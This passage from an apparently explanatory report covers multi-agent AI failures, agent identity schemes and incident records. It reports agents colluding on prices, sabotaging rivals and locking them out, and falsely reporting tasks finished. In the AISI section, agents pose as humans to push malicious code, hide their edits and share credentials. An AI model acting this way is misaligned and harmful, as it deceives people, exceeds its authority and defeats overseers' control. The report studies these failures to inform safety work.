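Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and δ, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first, then more and more often chose the price with the highest value. They started with no information about the market, and they had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate.

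Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured profit on a scale where 0 is what firms make under ordinary competition and 1 is what they would make as a single monopoly. The average was between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings. If competition would earn a firm £100 and monopoly £200, its program would earn £170 to £190. When one program cut its price, the other temporarily lowered its own as punishment, and then both gradually returned to the higher price. With three or four firms, the effect weakened, but prices stayed well above the competitive level.

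High prices alone would not prove coordination, because badly trained programs might also overcharge. So Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make retaliation work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted, the gain dropped from over 0.8 to 0.16. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory of earlier prices and so could not retaliate. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

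The weak point of the simulations is how slowly the programs learned. With middling settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take more than a year and a half for a shop that changed its price every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a real firm's costs and customers would also change while its program was still learning.

German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but they did not announce whether they were using it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had to infer this from the stations' prices. Two of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to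 oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures occurred within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't, for instance by having better managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would. A brand's head office may help all its stations pay for the software, whatever their local circumstances. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%.

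In their 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues compared local markets and found that adoption did not raise the margins of stations without local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted. In their 2020 draft, they had put the rise at 28% with two adopters and found no change with one. Clark and Ershov later reported that, in markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% where all had adopted, compared with markets where none had. If the software simply helped each station judge its customers better, a single adopter should have gained as well.

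The stations' behaviour resembles that of the simulated firms. In markets where every station had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A competitor therefore gains little by cutting first. The team could not see the software and does not know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, a shared supplier might have been coordinating their prices, which is different from two programs adapting to each other. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. Even if the programs did coordinate, this may have been lawful, since most competition law targets explicit agreements.

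### Why ten copies are not ten checks

Systems can also fail together without reacting to one another, by making the same mistake. This is called correlated error, and it matters most where people use several agents to check the same work.

A company might have ten agents check every contract for dangerous clauses. Suppose each agent misses 10% of them. If the agents' mistakes were independent, the chance that all ten would miss a given clause would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

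Now suppose the ten agents are copies of one model, and 5% of dangerous clauses use a wording that this model never recognises. The rest of its misses are random slips: each copy overlooks about 5.3% of the remaining clauses, which brings its total back to 10%. The chance that all ten miss a clause is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

All ten copies of the checker miss one dangerous clause in twenty. Adding a second copy cuts the miss rate from 10% to about 5.3%, but the other eight only lower it to 5%. Two checkers that each miss 10% but make independent mistakes would together miss only 1%. A manager who sees ten reports that a contract is safe may be far more confident than the evidence justifies.

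The 5% is a made-up example, and the real figure will depend on the model and the task. A shared blind spot also differs from an error that spreads between agents, as the AI Village's invented contact list did through a shared file. Keeping agents from reading one another's conclusions would help limit that spread, but it wouldn't remove a blind spot they all started with. To catch a shared blind spot, at least one checker has to work differently, such as a person, a conventional program or a model from another company. Even models from different companies may share some blind spots if they learned from similar text.

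The same problem affects the METR and Redwood investigation, which relied on many agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Using more of those agents could have caught random errors, but not misreadings that Sol was prone to make.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Correlated error carries over most directly to AI agents, probably in a stronger form. Two shops with different pricing formulas have no particular reason to go wrong on the same day, but thousands of agents doing different jobs for different owners can all run on one language model. Nearly all the agents in the July incident did.

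Cascades require systems that share a limited resource and use it faster than people can intervene, but those systems need not follow simple rules. The Artifactory outage in early July fits this description, since heavy traffic from some agents took down a service they all relied on. The selling program that ignored price was peculiar to the Flash Crash. A language-model agent could notice that buyers were disappearing and stop selling, but whether it would presumably depends on its instructions. An order to sell everything by the end of the day could have much the same effect as the fund's 9% rule.

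The bookseller spiral depended more on its fixed rules, which let Eisen predict the next price to five significant digits. Nobody could do that with two language models. A model is also trained on enough text about books to recognize $2 million as an odd price. But this kind of common sense doesn't reliably stop agents, as the AI Village agents' long search for the invented list showed. Feedback requires only that each response tends to provoke a larger one. For example, replies on the OpenAI agents' message board drew in more agents, which wrote more replies. The growth had no constant multiplier and was limited by the number of agents still running.

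The pricing simulations are the hardest to apply to language-model agents. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned from scratch and changed with every sale, whereas a company usually deploys a language model that has finished its training. That could make coordination less likely, since the model does not go through hundreds of thousands of rounds of punishment and reward. But coordination could also develop much faster, because the model has already been trained on text about price wars and how firms avoid them. Agents that can send messages could also propose prices to one another, which the simulated firms could not do.

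## What do experiments with groups of language-model agents show?

Language-model agents that can talk to one another settle on high prices much faster than the pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, which needed hundreds of thousands of rounds. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight agents, running on the company's Claude models, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

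The researchers then removed every direct channel between the agents, which still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed hard, though those prices would be close to cost. Anthropic does not report how far above the wholesale price the agents' prices settled, or whether the threat of retaliation kept them there, which Calvano and colleagues did test.

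### Three agents with conflicting orders

In another experiment, three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

Every model quickly treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage their work while protecting its own. Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, cleaned up the damage, agreed to a truce and asked for a human to step in. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models in the experiment, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were never settled.

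Things could go wrong even in runs that ended in a truce. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their conflict with a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up the tasks their users had set them. If the three users had been separate customers, two of them would have lost what they asked for through a deal that no human had approved.

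This is close to a purely emergent failure, since each instruction was reasonable and an agent working alone would have had no other agent to fight. But every agent started out unaware of the others, so the experiment can't show how much of the sabotage a one-line warning would have prevented.

### When more agents help

Groups of agents can also do useful work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, the researchers had independent agents search particular parts of the code. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

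However, the group had processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its findings came from places where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per unit of text processed. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so using both methods would have found more than using either alone.

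Building something together is harder for a group of agents than searching for flaws, where one agent's miss does not spoil another's work. The researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to write a fantasy game in 12 hours, and compared five Claude models. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few made it into the game because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 both shared files and completed most of their changes.

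The researchers also tried three sets of instructions: one told agents to form teams, another specified the teams, and a third made one agent chief executive. The results differed little, and all the games were bad.

### The same choice many times over

Part of the problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same choice. This is a form of correlated error, which also makes checks by ten copies less reliable than ten independent checks. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group to build something impressive, over half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

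Identical choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource. In 2024, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language-model agents manage simulated fisheries and pastures, and most models of the time took too much and destroyed the resource. Suppose a lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, the most it can hold, and whatever is left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 tonnes grow back to only 50, and the agents empty the lake the next month when they try to take 75 again.

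Newer models can still fail in this way. In one of Anthropic's 2026 experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted. The researchers suggest a forum where agents could agree on rules for sharing, but think its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the underlying model collaborates.

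Language models can fail to cooperate even when they have no conflict of interest. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, using a turn-based game in which an agent lost nothing by helping and the instructions explicitly told it to help.

### How a group talks itself into the wrong answer

A group of agents may choose badly even when its members together have the information they need. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job applicants, Ann and Ben. All four know the same two points in Ann's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others do not. They would choose Ben, by four points to two, if they shared everything they knew, but they would hire Ann if they discussed only what they all know.

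Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task. Anthropic ran such tasks 400 times for each model with groups of four agents, and compared the groups with a single agent that had all the facts. The single agents were right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17% to 36% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 50% of the time, so discussing the shared facts was leading most groups towards the wrong option.

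A different experiment shows the risk of making agents trust one another more. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning that a source might be unreliable, but it could identify the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making an agent more sceptical would help against the lying scout, but it would also make the agent more likely to dismiss the one agent with important information. OpenAI's July agents were too trusting, since they did not reliably distrust orders from their peers.

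VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) reports that 75% of debates between five agents ended with all five agreeing on the wrong outcome. The often-quoted figure comes from Outshift, a Cisco business that sponsored the article and develops software for coordinating agents. The article does not give the number of debates, the models or the questions. It also does not say how often one agent would have been wrong alone, so the figure could mean that debate misleads agents or just that the questions were hard.

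A few case studies show how groups of agents can make mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities under different arrangements. In one, the agents criticised one another's estimates, and the group dropped a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence. Later agents did not check whether earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last still produced a confident number. These are individual cases, so they are weak evidence of how common each problem is.

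### The Berkeley classification

Most failures in multi-agent systems are more mundane than sabotage or price-fixing. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, began with a puzzle: groups of agents often do little better on standard tests than simpler systems. The team, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, studied 150 records of agents at work and sorted what went wrong into 14 types of failure, in three categories:

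- System design issues, such as an agent that disobeys its task specification, repeats steps or loses the conversation history.
- Inter-agent misalignment, such as an agent that ignores another's input or does not ask for clarification when it needs to.
- Task verification, such as a final check that misses an error.

Human annotators working separately agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then built an AI judge to label more failures, and published more than 1,600 labelled records. The records cover seven software frameworks for running groups of agents on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

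Roughly a third of the failures fell under inter-agent misalignment, and the other two-thirds or so fell under design and verification. Inter-agent misalignment here mainly means poor communication, although VentureBeat's article describes these failures as coming from "misaligned goals". Two agents can have the same goal and still fail because one ignores the other's message.

The shares measure how failures are split among types, not how often systems fail or how much harm results. They also come from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are several generations old. If newer models have improved more at following a specification than at asking one another questions, the shares will have changed.

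They may apply even less to agents from different organisations, because the Berkeley team studied groups with a common coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the classification with failures among agents that serve separate principals and keep their information private. These agents have no shared conversation history, so they cannot lose it as the Berkeley groups did. They also have problems that the Berkeley groups did not, such as when one agent has an ability the task needs and the others never find out. A company that has fixed failures among its own agents has therefore not tested how they will work with a supplier's agents.

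### Two weeks in a live laboratory

The experiments so far put agents in fairly controlled situations, but in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let people interfere. In February 2026, they gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts, lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

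The team recorded at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, used up computing resources and passed unsafe practices to one another. Several reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

In one case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its whole email set-up after the researcher had approved the step twice. It lost access to its mail and never properly checked that the secret was gone. This does not meet the working test for a multi-agent incident, because no other agent contributed. Humans started most of the agents' actions during the study, so the many failures it lists were not all caused by interaction between agents.

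Shapira and colleagues had no comparison group and did not try to estimate failure rates. They were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists. They also ignored the warning in their software, OpenClaw, against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The study is therefore a poor guide to carefully run systems, but it is more informative about careless ones and about agents that have to deal with the public.

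The study is probably the source of the hazard entry that the OECD's incident monitor published in March. The entry does not name its source, but it mentions work from MIT, Stanford and elsewhere on interacting agents, and lists dangers similar to those in the study.

### Was the "digital arson" real?

The arson by AI agents that news outlets reported in May 2026 took place in a simulation. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's first account of it, describes a virtual town where the experimenters gave the agents more than 120 possible actions, including "commit arson", which the town's rules forbade.

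In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, needed energy to survive, and could vote on new rules or on removing one another. Four of the towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

| Model in the town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
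|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all gone in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all gone within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The crimes counted in the first account are thefts, assaults and arsons. The paper gives a different total for the mixed town, 237, possibly because numbers varied between runs. Two agents running on Gemini, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of those crimes, including 53 of the 55 arsons. Mira later cast the deciding vote to remove itself from the town, which some reports call "self-deletion".

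Emergence AI says that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But according to the paper's figures, the two Claude agents there committed only three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. The Grok agents changed far more, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. An agent's behaviour plausibly depends on its neighbours, but Akkil and colleagues report only one run of each town and make no causal claims about the models.

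The Claude town shows why a group shouldn't be judged by one measure. It had no crime, but it had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases, not counting 11 that agents had announced as experiments. Most involved agents begging for credits when they still had some. Its agents also voted in favor 98% of the time, which Emergence AI likens to a rubber stamp. An AI judge did the first search for deception, and it was often wrong. The records supported only 12 of the 28 cases it flagged in the mixed town.

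The OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), another machine-written entry in its monitor, classifies the episode as an "AI Incident" for harming virtual communities and property. But the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, and the monitor labelled the March research only a hazard. Counting multi-agent incidents from the monitor therefore requires reading the entries as well as the labels.

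Emergence AI has since run eight more simulations. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company found agents can easily work together to get around safety restrictions.

### What stronger models fix

Stronger models are better at spotting a lying source, get more of their changes into shared code, and more often end a conflict by agreement. But the improvement is uneven, and in the hidden-profile tasks even the best groups fell short of a single fully informed agent. Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence and good behavior by each agent do not automatically produce coordination.

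Instructions alone have a mixed record. Different team structures barely changed the results of the fantasy games. The virtual towns all had the same ban on arson, repeated in three places, but it held in one town and failed badly in another. Akkil and colleagues therefore recommend that the software around an agent block forbidden actions whatever the agent decides. This would have stopped the arson completely, but it is harder to apply to price-fixing, where each action is setting an ordinary price.

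More capable agents may also make some failures worse, since a model that is better at sharing code and keeping a truce may also be better at keeping a price agreement. Many of the experiments measure how badly agents cooperate, but in the July incident the agents cooperated well enough to attack another company. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a difficult balance between achieving cooperation and avoiding collusion and conflict.

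### How far staged settings predict deployment

These experiments are better at showing that a failure can happen than at predicting how often it will. Anthropic based the three-way conflict over one program on behaviour it had seen in real use, so at least that failure is not limited to experiments. But the researchers set up a conflict at the start of all 120 runs, and nobody knows how often companies give their agents incompatible orders.

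Anthropic expects deployed agents to behave less alike than the agents in its test groups, because they will run on different models and have different histories. This is reasonable for a marketplace with many firms, but it offers less reassurance about a single company that runs thousands of copies on similar tasks, as OpenAI did in July. The risk in that setting may be greater than the experiments suggest, since the largest game-building group had 80 agents and OpenAI's message board had 1,200.

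In its 2025 report, Gradient Institute recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do, and combining simulations with observations of real use. For the bakery chain's flour-buying agents, this could mean starting with simulated orders, then placing small real orders under a spending limit, and raising the limit only if the miller's agent responds as it did in the simulation.

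## How can an agent be identified and tied to someone responsible?

A bakery chain can cap what its own agent spends, but the miller still has to know whether an order really comes from that agent, and whom to call if the order makes no sense. An agent identifier is a verifiable label that ties an agent to its developer, its deployer and its authority to act. In practice, people use "agent ID" for the answer to any of four questions:

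| Question | What can answer it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the agent run on? | A digital fingerprint of the model's files | Which of the many agents on that model this is |
| Which running instance is it? | A short-lived certificate for one running program | Who sent it, and what it will do next |
| On whose authority does it act? | A signed permission that names the principal and sets limits | Whether the agent will respect the limits |
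| Who answers for it? | A register that links the agent to a named owner | Whether the law makes that owner pay |

Knowing which model an agent runs on would not help a miller tell a bakery's agent from a swindler's, because both may run on the same model. The person who authorises an agent can also be different from the person responsible for it. The bakery's manager might authorise an agent to order flour until Friday, while the head of IT, who set the agent up, still answers for it the following week. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) therefore separates ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act.

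### Proposals for agent identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one agent working for one user. The ID would contain a unique string of characters and link to information such as the developer's documentation, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

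Suppose a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent creates subagents to make the calls. If the telephone company records each subagent's ID, police can trace the subagents back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that police might manage this anyway using internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The user could also run the agents without a deployer and leave the IDs off, unless the telephone company refuses calls that lack an ID.

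Anyone who receives an agent's ID needs to know that nobody changed it in transit, that the named issuer issued it, and that the agent presenting it didn't copy it from another agent. Encryption and digital signatures can help with all of this, but they can't show that the issuer is honest or that its information is accurate. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 but had not updated the model's documentation since the original release.

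*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds two things that an ID could carry. Identity binding would link the agent to a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company. Certification would let a third party vouch for something about the agent, such as which tools it can use, and withdraw the certificate later. The link to a legal person need not be public. Chan and colleagues compare it to a car's licence plate and suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs it for legal action.

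Website log-ins already partly serve to identify agents and tie them to someone responsible. But a log-in for one website can't show that the same agent caused trouble on another, or link a subagent to the agent that created it.

Inside a company, an inventory of agents can replace a public registry. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) recommends that administrators be able to look up each agent's name, identifier, owner, permissions and past tasks. Reid and colleagues add that the owner should be a named person who oversees how the agent is set up and how it behaves. According to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, Singapore's cybersecurity agency advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and not to let one agent pass privileges to another without explicit authorisation.

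### One order, three firms

Suppose a hotel needs 300 towels. The manager lets the hotel's purchasing agent spend up to £2,000 by Friday. The purchasing agent hands the job to an agent run by a sourcing firm, which finds a textile mill. If every part of an identity system were in place, the order would go like this:

1. The hotel's identity system checks which program is asking, and issues the purchasing agent a certificate that lasts a few minutes and renews automatically. It also issues a signed permission. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that this should name the manager, the task, the tools the agent may use, the outside addresses it may contact, the budget and an expiry time.
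2. The purchasing agent delegates the job. The sourcing agent gets its own permission, which names the manager and both agents. This permission can only be narrower than the purchasing agent's: towels only, up to £1,800, by Thursday.
3. The sourcing agent presents the permission to the mill with its order, and signs the order with a secret key. A thief who copied the permission could not use it without the key.
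4. The mill's software verifies the signatures, compares the order with the limits, and checks that nobody has withdrawn the permission.
5. If the manager finds 300 towels in a cupboard on Wednesday, the hotel revokes the purchasing agent's permission. The sourcing agent's permission depends on it, so that stops working too.

If the sourcing agent also works for a second hotel, it should be able to keep working there. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid. Revocation can't undo an order that the mill has already accepted, so the first hotel would still have to ask the mill to cancel it.

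Subagents can together exceed a budget even when each one's permission is below it. Suppose the sourcing agent, which has an £1,800 limit, splits the job between two subagents and lets each spend up to £1,500. Together they could spend £3,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves money from the shared limit before issuing a single-use credential. Once one subagent had reserved £1,500, only £300 would remain, so the other's £1,500 order would fail.

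### Where the chain to a person breaks

The hotel may lose track of who is responsible for an order before it even sends the order. Reid and colleagues describe several ways this happens. An agent may act through an account that many people share, or serve many people without a record of who asked for which task. The company's identity system may also fail to link agents to people at all. Borrowed credentials are worse, because they make the wrong person appear responsible. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents used log-ins that uninvolved Hugging Face users had left exposed.

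Such shortcuts seem to be common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys.

Tracing responsibility can also fail between firms. The mill may have no reason to trust the hotel's identity system, and its software may be unable to interpret the hotel system's "towels only" restriction. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that would let the mill trace authority back through both agents to the manager.

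An order can be improper even when the chain of credentials is unbroken. If hidden instructions on a web page trick the sourcing agent into paying £1,800 for towels worth £200, every credential is still valid, so the mill knows who sent the order but has no way to see that the manager would never have wanted it.

Reid and colleagues write that mature standards can already close the gaps they describe, while Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone will not close theirs. Both can be right, because the hotel can fix its own records but can't make the mill adopt the same system, and nobody can tell from a credential what an agent will do next.

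### What the standards cover

Standards are furthest along for proving which program is running. The payments company Block already uses one of them in production: SPIFFE, an open standard for short-lived program certificates. Standards for delegating authority are weaker. OAuth, which lets a person give an app limited access to an account, handles a single handover well, but not a chain like the hotel's. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has received a draft that combines such standards for agents. In April 2026, the draft's security section was still a placeholder that read "TODO Security".

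Google's protocol for communication between agents lets a company publish a card with an agent's name, skills and log-in requirements. The company writes the card and can sign it, so a dishonest company can sign false claims.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an early stage of its work on agent identity. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the subject with five areas of work, including how to authenticate agents and how to prove afterwards who did what. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative the same month. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the concept paper contains no guidance a company could implement.

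Payments have more specific protocols. *Provable Authority* lists one from Google that ties a user's signed mandate to the contents of a transaction, one from OpenAI and Stripe for checkout, and one from Visa that identifies agents to shops. Shops have an obvious reason to check that a buyer's agent is allowed to pay, but a website where anyone can suggest a change to a program has much less reason to check an agent's authority. In July 2026, agents in a British government test used such a website to deceive real people.

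### Invented people on GitHub

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, ran agents through simulated computer networks to measure their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of a closed environment.

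In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It researched the project's maintainers, who approve changes, and invented people to pressure one of them. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), a second account posed as a human user and endorsed the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A maintainer rejected the code.

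An agent also left public messages inviting agents in other runs to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent deliberately left its log-in details where the others could find them. Later agents found and used what it had left, so the episode was partly a multi-agent incident, although a single agent made the fake endorsement using several names.

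AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. A mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not solve the task within its intended limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

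### What an identifier would have changed

An "AI agent" label would have helped only if the agent could not omit it. This agent was posing as a human, so GitHub had no reason to ask it for an agent ID. GitHub could have caught the fake endorsement by requiring proof that each account belonged to a different person, but it would have had to require this of human users too.

Account reuse is easier to prevent, at least in principle. If a credential works only with a key held by one run, and expires when the run ends, a later agent can't use it. The key also needs protection, since software is easy to copy. The law firm Lowenstein advises companies to check whether each machine identity is tied to a single system, purpose, owner and period. But the agents had used ordinary GitHub accounts, which do not expire when a test ends, and AISI could not have added them to an inventory without knowing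 they existed.

With a visible link to AISI, the people affected would have known whom to contact. Hyrax, a company that blogged about the case, says that a student who flagged the malicious change thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI told him otherwise. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in a week after the lockout.

But a verified identity would not have made the code safe, and a government institute's name might have made the maintainer less suspicious. A careful human reviewer stopped the code. Strict limits on where the agents could connect and what they could do there might have stopped them earlier, while still letting them download the tools they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. AISI is now building tighter network controls.

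### Can people stay anonymous?

Linking agents to people makes it harder to act anonymously. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that this could endanger people's safety, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. Even an ID without a name can expose what someone does, a risk that Chan and colleagues compared in their 2024 proposal to that of cookies, which track people across websites. If one personal agent does someone's shopping, reading and letter-writing, a record of where its ID appears would show much of what that person does each day.

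Cryptography offers a partial answer. With a zero-knowledge proof, an agent can show that it holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is. The most private versions also prevent a website from recognising the same holder twice, but this would let one person endorse their own code under two names, as the AISI agent did. A compromise is to give each person one pseudonym per website. GitHub could then see that two accounts had the same owner, but could not link them to the owner's bank account.

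Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents can have a large effect, such as when they make large payments or contact humans. An agent that proposes a code change to a stranger is contacting a human, so even this narrow rule could cover much ordinary online activity.

### People who will not register

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose files the developer has published, and run an agent with no deployer to register it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) points out that such an agent may still depend on other companies. Firms that rent out computing power could ask large customers whether they identify their agents, and banks and other services could turn away agents without an ID. Neither measure would stop a small agent that runs on a home computer and uses websites as a human would. Even well-meaning operators can't be relied on to identify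 their agents, since a government safety institute ran the agents that appeared on GitHub under false names.

One controller can also use many identities. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. Identity binding would make this harder, because every account would be tied to the same legal person. But a fraudster can set up several companies, each of which is a separate legal person. People can also lend their IDs, or break the link between two agents by copying one agent's instructions into the other by hand.

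### Who issues the credentials?

If banks and shops accept only agents with approved credentials, the issuers decide who can take part. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that people might then have to use agents from a few large deployers, even if those deployers log far too much or support their users' language poorly. An issuer that revoked a credential by mistake or under government pressure could shut someone out of everyday services.

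One suggested remedy is a free, automatic issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. This would help people who run their own agents. But Let's Encrypt only has to check that an applicant controls a website, and checking who is responsible for an agent takes more work.

Having many competing issuers would spread power, but customers may prefer whichever issuer asks the fewest questions. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did so without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite 2009 research that found sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. They suggest overseeing the certifiers and making them disclose how they check. Enforcing this would require authority over every issuer, which nobody has in open environments.

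## What must be recorded to reconstruct an incident?

The mill can use an identifier to find out who answers for an agent, but investigators need records to establish what the agent did. Lowenstein suggests testing those records by choosing one workflow with serious consequences and trying to work out, from the records alone, what instructions the agent had, what it did and which actions needed approval. The test also includes checking which records someone could edit and which would still exist 90 days later.

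For the hotel's order of 300 towels, a useful record would hold:

| What to record | In the towel order | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and limits | 300 towels by Friday, for at most £2,000 | Whether the agent went beyond its authority |
| Model version and settings | The exact model and tools the agent used | Whether a replay would test the same agent |
| Credentials | Which permission the agent used, but not its secret key | Whose authority the agent relied on |
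| Tool calls and results, with times | Each search, and the prices it returned | What happened, and in what order |
| Messages between agents | The full text, sender and recipient | How one agent influenced another |
| Approvals | The manager's consent, and what the manager saw | Whether a human agreed to this particular order |
| Shared reference number | One number on every message about the order, at all three firms | Which entries in different logs belong together |

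Gaps in these details are hard to fill later. OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate them and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also thought "PHASEONE" was a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

### Three complete logs and no explanation

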